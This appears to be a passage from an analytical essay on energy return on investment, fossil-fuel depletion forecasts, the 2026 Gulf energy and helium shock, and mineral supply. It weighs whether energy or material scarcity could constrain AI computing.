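In 2020 the world's fossil fuels returned about 8.5 units of final energy per unit of energy invested, but only 3.5 units of useful energy, so the ratio of useful to final energy (η) was about 0.41. Both returns are upper bounds, because the calculation leaves out the energy needed to build rigs, refineries and other equipment.

Whether EROI is falling therefore depends on the stage at which it is measured. Between 1971 and 2020, the final-stage return fell from 9.6 to 8.5, but the useful-stage return rose from 2.9 to 3.5 because devices became more efficient faster than fuel became harder to get. Natural gas was the exception, falling from 14.3 to 9.5.

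Returns fell much more steeply in some countries. Court and Fizaine cite estimates that Britain's final-stage return dropped from 13.8 in 2000 to 5.6 in 2012, as the North Sea fields declined, and that China's dropped from 11 to 5.3 between 1987 and 2012. China's economy grew about tenfold in those 25 years. The share of its energy left over after producing that energy fell from 91 to 81 per cent, but growth in total supply far outweighed this loss.

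### How much return does a society need?

If there is a minimum EROI for a modern society, a falling return could be dangerous well before it reaches 1:1. Hall, Balogh and Murphy (2009) made the first attempt to estimate that minimum in *What is the Minimum EROI that a Sustainable Society Must Have?* They started with oil at the well, then counted the energy used to refine and deliver it and to build and maintain vehicles and roads. They found that oil needs an EROI of about 3:1 at the well to provide useful transport.

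Hall has since extended this to a list of society's needs. In the Scientific American interview, he says a society needs a return of 5:1 to put grain in the truck, 7:1 to support the families of the driver, the farmer and the oil worker, 8:1 or 9:1 for education, and 10:1 or 11:1 for health care. Other versions of the list put the arts at 14:1. Hall says it is a guess that society stops working at 5:1 or 6:1, and Lambert and colleagues describe the higher figures on the list as increasingly speculative.

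Hall's ladder of EROI thresholds is hard to square with the arithmetic of net energy. When EROI falls from 11 to 8, the share of energy left for society falls only from 91 to 87.5 per cent, which is too small a drop to force it to give up health care. Hall gets the higher thresholds by counting families, schools and health care as costs of producing energy. This is partly reasonable, since oil workers need food and training. But most of what a society consumes is the purpose of the surplus energy, not a cost of producing it. If all consumption counted as a cost, every society would have an EROI of 1:1.

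Lambert and colleagues looked for a threshold in data. They had no direct figures for most countries' energy industries, so they built a substitute from prices. Pakistan, for example, paid $7.5 billion for 126 million barrels of imported oil in 2009. Its economy used about 24 megajoules for each dollar of output, so earning the money took as much energy as 30 million barrels contain. That gives its imported oil an EROI of about 4:1. For all fuels together, the formula amounts to

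societal EROI = (GDP / energy used) × (energy that a dollar of fuel contains)

They compared this ratio with the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. The ratio alone accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in the index between countries, and the ratio and energy use per person together accounted for 84 per cent. Every country with a ratio below 15:1 except Iceland scored under 0.7 on the index. Above roughly 20:1 or 30:1, a higher ratio brought little further improvement.

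The weakness of this comparison is that GDP is on both sides, as the numerator of societal EROI and as a component of the index. Since Lambert and colleagues assumed roughly the same fuel prices everywhere, a country gets a high ratio mainly by producing a lot of GDP per joule. Denmark scores 62:1 and Canada 18:1 at almost the same level of development, and the gap mainly reflects output per joule rather than the quality of their oil wells. At the lower end, Kazakhstan and Senegal have similar ratios, 10:1 and 11:1, but nearly all Kazakh women can read, compared with only 39 per cent of Senegalese women. The correlation is at least as good evidence that rich countries use energy productively as it is that a high EROI makes countries rich.

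Fizaine and Court (2016), in *Energy expenditure, economic growth, and the minimum EROI of society*, asked a narrower question: how much could the United States spend on energy and still grow? They used data from 1960 to 2010 and controlled for investment, population and unemployment. Growth tended to stop when energy spending exceeded 11 per cent of GDP. They converted this share into an EROI with a formula that their 2023 review explains:

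EROI = GDP × (1 + m) / (energy price × energy sold)

Here m is the energy industry's profit margin. Without a margin, EROI is the inverse of energy's share of GDP, or about 9:1 when the share is 11 per cent. A margin of around a fifth raises it to their threshold of 11:1. The formula assumes that a dollar spent in the energy industry uses as much energy as an average dollar spent elsewhere, though drilling and refining probably use more energy per dollar.

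This is the most careful of the three studies, but it measures the effects of expensive energy, and energy can become expensive for reasons other than depletion. The two big jumps in spending during the period it covers followed the Arab oil embargo of 1973 and the Iranian revolution. Oil wells did not suddenly need several times as much energy in those years. In Fizaine and Court's Granger tests, energy spending helped predict growth, but such tests cannot distinguish a rise in spending caused by an embargo from one caused by depletion. In their later review, Court and Fizaine call the statistical evidence fragile because so few recessions have followed surges in energy spending.

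They also doubt that a fixed minimum exists. A society with better engines and insulation can do the same things with less net energy, so it can live with a lower return. In *An estimation of different minimum exergy return ratios required for society*, Court (2019) measures returns in exergy, the part of energy that can do work. He estimates that the minimum return for the world fell from just over 20 in 1900 to about 6 in the 1970s and has stayed there since. He suggests that actual returns kept falling and that the narrowing gap between actual and minimum returns may partly explain slower growth over the past forty years, but says researchers still need to measure that gap.

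Dupont and colleagues estimated an EROI of 9.4 for the whole world economy in 2018, which means that the energy sector used about 11 per cent of the energy it produced. This figure is not directly comparable with Fizaine and Court's minimum of 11:1 for economic growth, because it is for final energy worldwide and theirs is for primary energy in the United States. The lower value therefore does not show that the world economy can no longer grow. Dupont and colleagues regard the published minimums as hardly comparable because their methods, boundaries and aims differ.

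### What replaces fossil fuels?

A falling return on oil matters less if another energy source has a decent return. Electricity has an advantage because electric motors and heaters waste much less energy than engines do. Aramendia and colleagues calculated that a renewable electricity source needs an EROI of 4.6, on average, to provide as much net useful energy as fossil fuels.

By their averages, one unit of energy invested in fossil fuels delivers 8.5 units. Subtracting the invested unit leaves 7.5, which become about 3.1 units of useful energy at 41 per cent efficiency. An electricity source with an EROI of 4.6 has 3.6 units left after the same subtraction. These also become about 3.1 useful units if electric devices are about 86 per cent efficient, as the result implies.

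| Fossil fuel or use | Useful energy per unit invested | EROI at which renewable electricity matches it |
|---|---|---|
| All fossil fuels | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Oil products | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Coal products | 7.2 | 9.0 |
| Natural gas | 9.5 | 10.6 |
| Road transport | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Low-temperature heating | 14.1 | 14.3 |

Electricity can compete with petrol in cars at a low EROI because engines lose most of the fuel's energy as heat. Gas boilers waste little energy, so electricity needs a much higher EROI to compete in heating, at least with ordinary electric heaters. If heat pumps provided most low-temperature heating, the average EROI electricity needs to compete would fall from 4.6 to 2.2.

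The energy returns of solar and wind power are well above the average threshold. Murphy, Raugei and colleagues (2022), in *Energy Return on Investment of Major Energy Carriers*, adjusted published estimates to consistent boundaries at the point of use. The harmonized values that Aramendia and colleagues took from the literature have a median of 11.4 for solar panels and 23.6 for wind. Such estimates add up the energy used in each manufacturing step and can miss some steps. In one comparison that Aramendia and colleagues cite, a fuller count raises the energy invested by 13 to 33 per cent, which would lower the solar median to between 8.6 and 10.1.

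These medians leave out the energy lost and used in coping with nights and calm weather. To estimate it, Aramendia and colleagues used eight published scenarios for low-carbon power systems in Europe and the United States. In one of the most demanding, American grid operators discard 14 per cent of solar and wind output because supply exceeds demand, and store 25 per cent. Suppose batteries return 80 per cent of the electricity they take in and, as Charles Barnhart and Sally Benson estimated for lithium-ion batteries in 2013, store ten times the energy it took to make them over their lives. The return on solar power then falls from 11.4 to about 7, and on wind from 23.6 to about 12. Both are still above 4.6, but solar drops below the thresholds for coal and gas. Aramendia and colleagues found the same pattern.

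Computers run only on electricity, so the energy wasted in car engines doesn't strengthen the case for powering data centres with solar panels. Solar electricity should be compared with electricity from a gas-fired power station rather than with gas at the wellhead, because the station loses roughly half of the fuel's energy.

For nuclear power, estimates differ far more. The 2014 review by Hall and colleagues gave a mean of 14:1, while Daniel Weißbach and colleagues calculated 75:1 in 2013. Much depends on how the industry enriches uranium, since the old gaseous diffusion plants used around fifty times as much electricity as modern centrifuges. The power plant's lifetime also matters. The difference between the estimates has little effect on net energy, because a return of 14:1 leaves society 93 per cent of the output and 75:1 leaves almost 99 per cent.

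The lowest estimates of solar power's EROI would matter if they were correct. In 2013 Pedro Prieto and Hall estimated an EROI of about 2.5:1 for Spanish solar plants. They included roads, fences, guards, insurance and administration, often by converting money spent into energy. In 2016 Ferruccio Ferroni and Robert Hopkirk included labour, capital and the cost of fitting solar power into the grid. They estimated a return of about 0.8:1 in places like Switzerland, which would mean that solar panels there never produce as much energy as is invested in them.

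Marco Raugei and more than twenty colleagues replied in 2017 that Ferroni and Hopkirk had used outdated data, counted some energy inputs twice and underestimated the return by about a factor of ten. They also objected to comparing this broad count for solar with a narrower one for nuclear power. The reply is convincing on the 0.8:1 figure. Prieto and Hall's result is harder to dismiss, because guards and fences use energy and most studies ignore them. But a fair comparison would also include the guards and fences at gas fields and reactors. The solar plants Prieto and Hall studied also date from around 2008, when panels cost many times what they do now, so converting spending into energy gives a much larger energy investment than it would today.

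### Does growth have to end when EROI falls?

Hall and colleagues argued in 2014 that a falling EROI forces society to devote more of its energy and economic activity to getting energy, which leaves less money for the non-essential purchases that often drive growth. They are right about the direction, but the size of the effect depends on the starting point. If EROI fell from 8.5 to 5, the share of energy left for other uses would fall from 88 to 80 per cent. Producers could make up the loss by raising total output by about 10 per cent. That would take between four and five years if output grew at 2.2 per cent a year, the rate at which world energy demand grew in 2024.

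EROI is a ratio, so it does not determine how much energy a society has. If output doubled while EROI halved from 20 to 10, net energy would still rise by almost 90 per cent. The energy writer Gail Tverberg, who is not optimistic about energy supplies, wants researchers to pay more attention to total net energy. Greentech Media quotes her along with several harsher critics. Michael Liebreich, who founded the research firm BloombergNEF, calls EROI "absolutely useless", mainly because it does not account for how scarce the invested energy is or how long the return takes. Euan Mearns, who came up with the net energy cliff, now prefers to discuss how fast a source delivers net energy.

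Hall told the same outlet that most such attacks were specious. He mainly argued that a high EROI frees people to do other things, while a very low one would put most of them to work supplying energy. He said society could survive at 2.5:1, but with fewer possibilities. This is a sensible defence of the measure, but much milder than his earlier guess that society fails at 5:1 or 6:1. He also conceded that EROI suits a finite oil field better than a wind farm, whose return depends on how long it runs.

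Energy sources that take more energy to produce tend to cost more money over the long run, but the relationship is loose. Fizaine and Court (2016), in *The energy-economic growth relationship*, found that fossil fuel prices since 1800 tended to be high when EROI was low. Murphy (2013), in *Implications of declining EROI on oil production*, argued that the price of oil rises much more steeply once its EROI falls below about 10. But Hall said that fracked oil wells had an EROI of 12:1 or more and "basically were a financial failure", and that he was not sure why. One likely reason is that the wells needed a lot of capital and labour, which EROI leaves out unless someone converts them into energy.

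People will also accept a poor energy return when it gives them a more useful kind of energy. A coal-fired power station burns about three units of coal energy for each unit of electricity it delivers. This is considered worthwhile because electricity can run a motor or a computer and coal cannot. The same reasoning can justify using cheap natural gas to extract oil from tar sands. But the cheap energy has to come from somewhere, and as Hall rightly insists, a source with an EROI below 1:1 cannot be a net supply of energy for society as a whole, whatever the price.

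Technical change is the hardest part of future EROI to predict. Court and Fizaine describe EROI as falling when people use up the best deposits and sites, and rising when they improve their methods. Lambert and colleagues infer from the declining EROI of the major fuels that depletion has the stronger effect. This has been true for fossil fuels at the well in recent decades, but the same reasoning does not apply to solar panels. Good solar sites do fill up, but using sunlight today does not reduce tomorrow's supply, and manufacturers keep making panels more efficient.

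Hall suggested in 2013 that American economic growth had stopped or soon might, but the economy has since grown by about a third. He would subtract some of that growth to account for rising debt. His argument would be much stronger for a society whose only remaining fuel was corn ethanol, to which he gives an EROI of around 1:1. A society that replaces oil with solar and wind power must instead use most of the energy needed for these sources before it gets any back. Aramendia and colleagues warn that a rapid build-out could temporarily reduce the net energy available for other uses, even though solar panels and wind turbines typically generate as much energy as was used to build them within about three years.

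## Would scarcer fossil fuels or minerals stop computing?

A falling energy return causes few problems while total energy output keeps rising. Some writers expect total output to fall too, and think AI development would then suffer along with everything else. *The great energy descent (short version)* (2022) makes this case most fully. It summarizes three long posts on the EA Forum, the website of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways to do good. The summary won a prize in a contest for criticism of the movement.

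### The case for an energy descent

Companies extract the best and nearest oil deposits first, so the remaining ones are smaller, deeper or harder to process. The author expected world oil production to decline before 2040 and thought it might never return to its November 2018 level. Gas and coal would last somewhat longer. Fewer people could afford these fuels each year, though the world would not run out of any of them.

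The author also doubts that other sources can replace the whole fossil system in time. Factories use fossil heat to make solar panels and turbines, and diesel trucks and ships carry the parts. The equipment needs metals, and each tonne takes more energy to mine as ores get poorer. An energy shortage would therefore reduce the supply of metal for new energy sources. A mine takes 7 to 15 years to open and a nuclear plant 10 to 15 years to build, while past energy transitions took 50 to 70 years. The author thinks higher prices would not solve the problem because expensive energy causes recessions, when few investors will pay for a smelter or reactor that takes decades to earn its money back.

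Scarcity would hurt computing mostly indirectly. The author conceded that AI uses a very small fraction of the world's energy. But AI also needs patient investors, stable finance and chip factories, which depend on suppliers in many countries and can lose weeks of work in a one-minute blackout. In a long recession, companies would cut spending on anything that did not pay off quickly. The author put the probability of an energy descent in the coming decades at more than 85 per cent, but thought the descent would change little if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, arrived within ten years.

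Nate Hagens, who hosts the podcast *The Great Simplification*, applied similar reasoning to AI in early 2026, in response to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei had compared powerful AI to a country of geniuses in a data centre, and Hagens replied that such a country would need copper, concrete, water and power lines. He pointed out that silver had passed $115 an ounce, which made it 40 per cent of the cost of a solar panel, and that expected demand for copper was far above projected supply. He also doubted that the economy could physically grow by 10 to 20 per cent a year, as Amodei imagines. Yet he said that AI was already outbidding other users for energy, water and land, and if he is right, AI would be among the last users to run short.

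Dave Denkenberger, a co-founder of ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, discussed the posts at length with their author and still disagreed. He expects companies to scale up any solution that is already on the market, because a shortage would make it enormously profitable. The author thinks prices cannot stay high long enough to pay for the scale-up.

### Peak-oil forecasts and what happened

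In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert fitted a bell-shaped curve to American oil production and predicted a peak between 1965 and 1970. Production did peak in 1970, which made his method famous. He also expected world output to peak around 2000 at about 34 million barrels a day. Actual output in 2000 was about twice that and still rising.

Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère predicted in 1998 that the output of conventional oil, the kind that flows from ordinary wells, would start to fall before 2010. They were nearly right, since the International Energy Agency (IEA) dates the peak to 2008. But total supply kept growing because American companies had learned to extract the oil trapped in shale by fracturing the rock. By 2018 the United States was producing more oil than in 1970. Hubbert's curve had worked for the oil that companies could extract with the methods of his time.

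The 2022 posts also relied on several newer forecasts, which have been no more accurate. They cited a 2020 poll in which almost two-thirds of American energy executives thought the country's oil output had peaked, but output set a new record in 2023 and kept rising. They also cited a warning from the oil company Total that the world could be short of 10 million barrels a day by 2025, but the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* reports that use of oil, gas and coal each reached a record high in 2024.

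A war in the Middle East cut oil supply sharply in 2026, but the figures from before the war show no sign of depletion. According to Frontier Africa Reports' *Global Oil Demand to Fall 420,000 Barrels in 2026, says IEA* (2026), supply had fallen by 12.8 million barrels a day since February, to 95.1 million in April. That implies about 108 million before the war, compared with just over 100 million in November 2018. The IEA had forecast demand of about 105 million for 2026, so the world was heading for a surplus. Some of the growth in supply since 2018 came from biofuels and liquids from gas wells, and crude oil alone grew much less.

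The next forecast could be right even though earlier ones failed. Output from shale wells falls quickly, and in 2025 the IEA estimated that nearly 90 per cent of recent spending on oil and gas production only offset declines at existing fields. If investors stopped paying for new wells, supply would drop within a few years. Still, people have predicted an imminent peak for decades and have repeatedly underestimated how much supply higher prices and new methods would add, so an estimate of 85 per cent seems too confident.

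Official outlooks now project that oil use will level off or fall because people want less of it. The IEA's World Energy Outlook, published in November 2026, projects oil use of about 101 million barrels a day in 2035 under the policies governments have announced, or 97 million if they respond strongly to the Iran war, according to Khaleej Times' *Energy-security response to Iran war could cut oil demand by 4%* (2026). Electric vehicles account for much of the difference from today. If governments only keep existing policies, oil and gas use will keep growing until 2050, according to Révolution Énergétique's *Le monde ne se décarbone pas assez vite* (2026).

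For gas, the agency is more concerned about a glut. Segye Ilbo's *LNG 홍수 온다는데* (2026), a Korean report on the outlook, says that the world's capacity to export liquefied natural gas will grow from 610 to 940 billion cubic metres a year by 2035, which is 70 to 260 billion more than buyers will want. The expected growth in solar power is much faster, as figures from Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026) show:

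| Electricity generated (TWh a year) | 2025 | 2035, announced policies | 2035, existing policies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2,723 | 9,381 | 8,347 |
| Coal | 10,868 | 9,117 | 9,949 |

The agency does not call its scenarios forecasts, and for many years it greatly underestimated solar power. Even in its scenario based on existing policies, though, solar output triples in a decade. Trucks have also changed faster than expected in the posts, which relied on a 2015 book's argument that batteries were too heavy for freight. More than a fifth of the heavy trucks sold in China in 2025 were electric.

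### How long would the oil last?

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) uses IEA data to estimate the world's remaining oil resources at 33,400 exajoules (EJ). People use 193 EJ a year, so at constant use the oil would last 33,400 / 193 = 173 years.

Growth shortens this considerably. If use starts at D a year and grows at a rate r, the total used after t years is (D/r)(e^(rt) − 1). Setting this equal to the resource R and solving for t gives

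t = (1/r) × ln(1 + rR/D)

With growth of 2 per cent a year, t = ln(1 + 0.02 × 173) / 0.02, or about 75 years. Finding twice as much oil would add only 29 years, because people would be using it so much faster by then. The same calculation for the other fossil fuels, with resources and yearly use from the same paper, gives:

| Fuel | Years at constant use | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | 173 | 75 |
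| Natural gas | 185 | 77 |
| Coal | 3,250 | 210 |

Problems would start well before these dates, because an oil field's output falls before the field is empty. With 2 per cent growth, half of the oil would be gone after 50 years, and on a symmetrical curve like Hubbert's, production would start to fall at about that point.

Companies and governments report proved oil reserves of about 1.7 trillion barrels, compared with resources of 6.2 trillion. These reserves would last 48 years at present rates of use, or about 34 if use grew 2 per cent a year. But reserves include only the oil that companies have already found and could extract profitably with present methods, and no company pays to prove oil that it won't sell for half a century. Proved reserves were roughly 680 billion barrels in 1980 and have since more than doubled, even though people have burned more than a trillion barrels in that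 time.

Not all of that increase is reassuring. Several OPEC governments raised their figures sharply in the 1980s without announcing comparable discoveries, and much of the later increase was Canadian bitumen and very heavy Venezuelan oil. The figure for resources includes rock that has to be heated before it yields any oil. Much of that oil may never be worth extracting, especially if electric cars keep the price of oil low. Resources are therefore probably too high an estimate of what people could eventually use, while reserves are too low.

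### The energy trap

Even a slow decline in fossil fuels could be dangerous if people waited for it before building replacements. In 2011 the physicist Tom Murphy called this the energy trap. Solar farms and reactors need most of their energy input before they produce any power, so if energy is already short, builders have to take it from homes and factories, and voters may prefer to burn the remaining fuel.

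The size of this sacrifice depends on the energy payback time, the number of years a plant must run to produce the energy used to build it. If supply falls by a fraction d each year and new plants have a payback time of P years, replacing the loss takes a share d × P of all energy.

| Energy payback time | Share needed if supply falls 2% a year | Share needed if supply falls 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
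| 1 year | 2% | 5% |
| 2 years | 4% | 10% |
| 4 years | 8% | 20% |

Murphy assumed an energy source that lasts 40 years and returns ten times the energy put into it, so it takes four years to return that energy. A society that lost 2 per cent of its energy would then have to give up another 8 per cent to replace it, and few governments would survive that. Large solar plants now return the energy put into them in about a year. Storage and new power lines add to this, but even at two years the society would give up 4 per cent, half of Murphy's figure. Some of that would not be a new sacrifice, because factories already use energy to make solar panels.

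The harder problem is replacing fossil fuels quickly enough. Solar generation is growing by about 600 terawatt-hours a year, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). That is 2.2 EJ of electricity, which can replace perhaps 4 to 6 EJ of fuel, because engines and power stations waste much of the energy in their fuel. Fossil fuels supply about 520 EJ a year. If their supply fell by 2 per cent a year, the annual loss would be about 10 EJ, and solar power's present growth would replace roughly half of it. If supply fell by 5 per cent a year starting now, that growth would replace only a fifth of the loss, and the posts' fears would be justified. A decline that started in the 2040s would be far less dangerous, because solar power would by then be several times larger.

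The oil and gas shortage of 2026 did not stop investment in energy. The IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* (2026) projects that the world will invest $3.4 trillion in energy that year, slightly more than in 2025. France also began building dozens of nuclear reactors after the oil shock of 1973. Neither case is a severe test of whether investment can continue through scarcity, though. In 2026, for example, most of the world's solar panels came from Chinese factories, which run largely on coal power rather than oil or gas.

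### Who loses first in a shortage?

Data centres use about 1.5 EJ of electricity a year, or a quarter of one per cent of the 633 EJ of energy that the world uses. If the total energy supply fell by a fifth, data centres could run as before on 0.3 per cent of what was left. Their access to that energy would depend on who else wanted it and how much each buyer could pay.

An Nvidia H100 chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts. If the price of electricity tripled from 10 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run it for a year would cost $3,700 instead of $1,200. If the chip and its share of the server cost $40,000 and last five years, the hardware adds $8,000 a year, so the total cost would rise by about a quarter. An aluminium smelter uses about 14,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne of metal. The same price rise would increase its electricity cost from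 $1,400 to $4,200 a tonne, more than the metal usually sells for, and the smelter would close. This is roughly what happened in Europe in 2022, when high gas prices shut down smelters and fertilizer plants but data centres kept running.

Owners of data centres can't always count on outbidding everyone else for energy. Politicians who had to choose between cooling homes and training a model might not let the market decide. A 2025 Texas law lets grid operators disconnect large new users, including data centres, in an emergency. Politicians will also be more tempted to restrict computing as it grows and becomes more noticeable. If its energy use rose tenfold while other use stayed the same, its share would be more than 2 per cent.

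The indirect route that the 2022 posts describe is more plausible than a lack of electricity. AI companies depend on investors who expect large profits later, and a long recession could make those investors leave even if every data centre had enough power. How likely this is depends on how much a shortage would damage the whole economy, and economists disagree widely about that. But if a company lost its funding, someone else could buy its chips cheaply and run them.

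### The gas and oil disruption of 2026

The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. It closed to most shipping in February 2026 during the war with Iran. In March, Iranian strikes damaged Ras Laffan in Qatar, the world's largest natural gas facility, and the Qataris expected repairs to take at least three years. Traffic through the strait increased after an interim peace agreement in June but remained well below normal, according to the IEA's *Gas Market Report, Q3-2026* (2026). Anews' *Hormuz supply shock reshaping how countries meet their energy needs* (2026) reported that by November the world had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil and 60 billion cubic metres of gas from the Gulf.

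The IEA calls this the largest energy supply shock in history. The lost oil equals about 27 days of world use, and the lost gas about five days. The speed of the loss was more alarming than its size. World oil supply fell by 12 per cent in about two months, whereas depletion that cut output by 2 per cent a year would take six years to have the same effect.

Electricity use still grew, and the IEA's mid-year update forecast growth of 3.6 per cent for 2026, up from 3 per cent in 2025. Wholesale prices in the second quarter were more than 30 per cent higher than a year earlier in Japan and the European Union, but rose by less than 10 per cent in India and barely changed in the United States. Several countries burned more coal to save gas. The high prices held down electricity use mainly in poorer countries that import liquefied gas, such as Pakistan and Bangladesh.

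This pattern was lucky for AI companies, because the United States has more data centres than any other country and produces its own gas. American gas can reach foreign buyers only through export terminals, so a shortage abroad raises prices less at home than it does overseas. A shortage that started in the United States would have affected AI much more.

Oil supply had recovered enough by autumn for stocks to rise by 52 million barrels in October, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Erstmals wird weltweit mehr gekühlt als geheizt* (2026). The crisis has not changed the long-term outlook much. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, writes that the International Energy Agency's main scenarios are close to last year's, and that renewables become the world's largest energy source in the early 2040s.

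The world therefore absorbed a sudden loss of oil far larger than depletion could cause in one year. That counts against the idea that the economy would break down at the first serious shortage. It doesn't show how well the economy would cope with a permanent decline in oil supply, because governments got through 2026 partly by agreeing to release 400 million barrels from emergency stocks, which they could do only because they expected to refill them.

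Chipmakers faced a more direct threat from the loss of helium. They use the gas to carry heat away from silicon wafers, and it has no affordable substitute. The physicist Moses Chan estimated in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that neon might cost 10,000 times as much. Qatar produced about 30 per cent of the world's helium. Taiwan, which makes most of the leading AI chips, was especially exposed. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* that Taiwan bought nearly 88 per cent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier.

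The spot price of helium tripled and American exports rose by 70 per cent, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. But a chemistry professor who spoke to Marketplace in November had not heard of any chip plant shutting down. The South Korean memory maker SK Hynix said it would almost certainly be unaffected because of its stocks and range of suppliers.

A university laboratory had a much harder time. In CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues*, Joe Sachleben of the University of Chicago recalls that his supplier offered half of the previous year's amount, so his team had to consider which of its research magnets to give up. Chipmakers use about a fifth of the world's helium and can pay far more for it than most laboratories. But smaller chip companies had less secure supplies than SK Hynix. Polar Semiconductor in Minnesota said one of its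 three suppliers had restricted deliveries.

### Minerals: trade shocks and exhaustion

Helium is not the only material that chip and energy companies buy from a few places.

| Material | Use | Where supply is concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | Wiring in chips, data centres, grids and solar farms | Chile, Peru and the Democratic Republic of Congo mine about half; China refines almost half |
| Gallium | Power electronics, radio chips and LEDs | China produces nearly all |
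| Helium | Cooling during chip production | The United States and Qatar produce most |
| High-purity quartz | Crucibles for melting silicon | Mines near Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply most |

A war, an export ban or a storm can cut off any of these without reducing the amount in the ground. Gallium is about as common in the Earth's crust as lead. Producers extract it from bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and most companies outside China stopped because they could not match Chinese prices. China began to require export licences in 2023, banned sales to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban about a year later. Other countries could end their dependence on China by adding gallium extraction to their alumina refineries, which would take years but no new mines.

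Quartz supplies faced a similar test in September 2024, when Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine. Both mining companies stopped work but restarted within weeks, and chipmakers relied on their stocks. Quartz itself is one of the most common minerals on Earth. Companies could purify lower grades or make synthetic quartz, at a higher price.

Exhaustion, by contrast, would raise costs for decades in every country, even with open trade and heavy investment. Helium might eventually come close to this, because it escapes into the air after use and nobody can cheaply recover it. The US Geological Survey's estimates of known helium resources amount to about 200 years of present production. However, most helium is a by-product of natural gas, so its supply depends on how much gas companies extract. If they extracted much less, chipmakers would need helium from fields developed specifically for it.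 This is one of the few direct links between the decline of a fossil fuel and chipmaking.

Copper is the best candidate for a serious long-term constraint. Miners already dig up and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal, and halving the ore's grade doubles that amount. In 2025 the IEA projected that existing and planned mines would fall about 30 per cent short of demand by 2035, which supports Hagens's warning. But such projections leave out mines that nobody has planned yet, and they can't show how far higher prices would reduce demand. Data centres would be among the last buyers to give up copper. At the common estimate of 27 tonnes per megawatt, a one-gigawatt site needs 27,000 tonnes. Even at $15,000 a tonne, that copper would cost about $400 million, around 1 per cent of the cost of the site, including its chips.

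The economist Julian Simon thought that such shortages generally resolve themselves. In 1980 he made a bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted that growing populations would run short of resources. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the total price, adjusted for inflation, had risen by 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if it had fallen, Ehrlich's group would. It fell by more than half, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

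Substitution was part of the reason. Packagers replaced tin with aluminium and plastic, and telephone companies began to replace copper cables with glass fibre. Each switch reduced demand for the original metal without any global plan. Solar manufacturers are now replacing silver with copper in their cells' electrical contacts because of the price of silver.

Simon was also lucky with his dates. Metals were expensive in 1980, and a recession soon cut demand for them. When Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later tested the same bet on other ten-year periods since 1900, they found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. The bet was also about metals, which can often replace one another. Energy sources can too, but nothing can replace energy itself.

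### Materials for a much larger solar supply

The 2022 posts rely heavily on a study by the Geological Survey of Finland, which found that the world lacks the metals to replace fossil fuels. Much of that result comes from assuming that grids would need about four weeks of battery storage, or about 2,200 terawatt-hours at today's rate of electricity use. At 0.1 kilograms of lithium per kilowatt-hour, the batteries would take 220 million tonnes of lithium, several times the known reserves. Twelve hours of storage would take only about 4 million tonnes. A commenter on *The great energy descent (short version)* objected to the four-week assumption and suggested using batteries for daily storage and extra capacity or fossil backup for longer gaps. The author agreed that the series should compare more scenarios but said that the speed of manufacturing was a bigger concern than storage.

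Damon Binder, who studies how fast an economy run by advanced AI could grow, made a more favourable estimate in 2026. He designed a solar power system to use as little material as possible, with very thin panels, iron-based batteries and power lines 1,000 kilometres long. He then compared the materials it would need with known supplies at four sizes, from 18 terawatts (TW), about as much power as the world uses now, to 6,000 TW, which would take all the land on Earth. The last column, calculated from his figures, shows the size at which the system would use up present reserves of each element. The other figures are in millions of tonnes.

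| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1,000 TW | 6,000 TW | Reserves | Resources | Reserves used up at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | at most 0.19 | not given | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 | over 90,000 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 | not given | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 25.9 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | over 350 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 15.9 | 88.4 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 | 1,100 TW |
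| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 60.6 | 361 | 95 | over 2,000 | 1,600 TW |

At the present scale of energy use, solar panels would take about a third of caesium reserves and come nowhere near exhausting any other element. Demand for caesium and iodine would exceed reserves before 100 TW, but neither shortage would necessarily stop the expansion. Seawater contains vast amounts of iodine, though extracting it would cost more, and Binder thinks engineers could design panels without caesium. Copper would last much longer, but by Binder's figures the build-out would exceed even known copper resources at about 1,700 TW. That is less than a third of the way to covering most of the land, the point at which he writes that copper would first become a limit.

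His design depends on perovskite cells, which companies do not yet make on a large scale. It also depends on equipment that lasts only a year, so recyclers would have to recover nearly all of the material every year. If they lost 1 per cent of the iodine in a 100 TW system, replacing it would take almost three times the world's present iodine production.

Present-day equipment needs far more metal. The IEA estimated in 2021 that solar farms contain about 2.8 kilograms of copper per kilowatt of peak capacity. Because of nights and clouds, a panel delivers roughly a sixth of its peak on average, so each kilowatt of average power takes about 17 kilograms. An 18 TW supply would need some 300 million tonnes of copper, or 13 years of mining and a third of reserves, not counting new grids. A 60 TW supply would need all of the reserves. Builders would have to use less copper long before that. They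 could turn to aluminium, which already carries the current in most overhead power lines and is about a thousand times as common as copper in the Earth's crust.

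## Is electricity supply limiting AI now?

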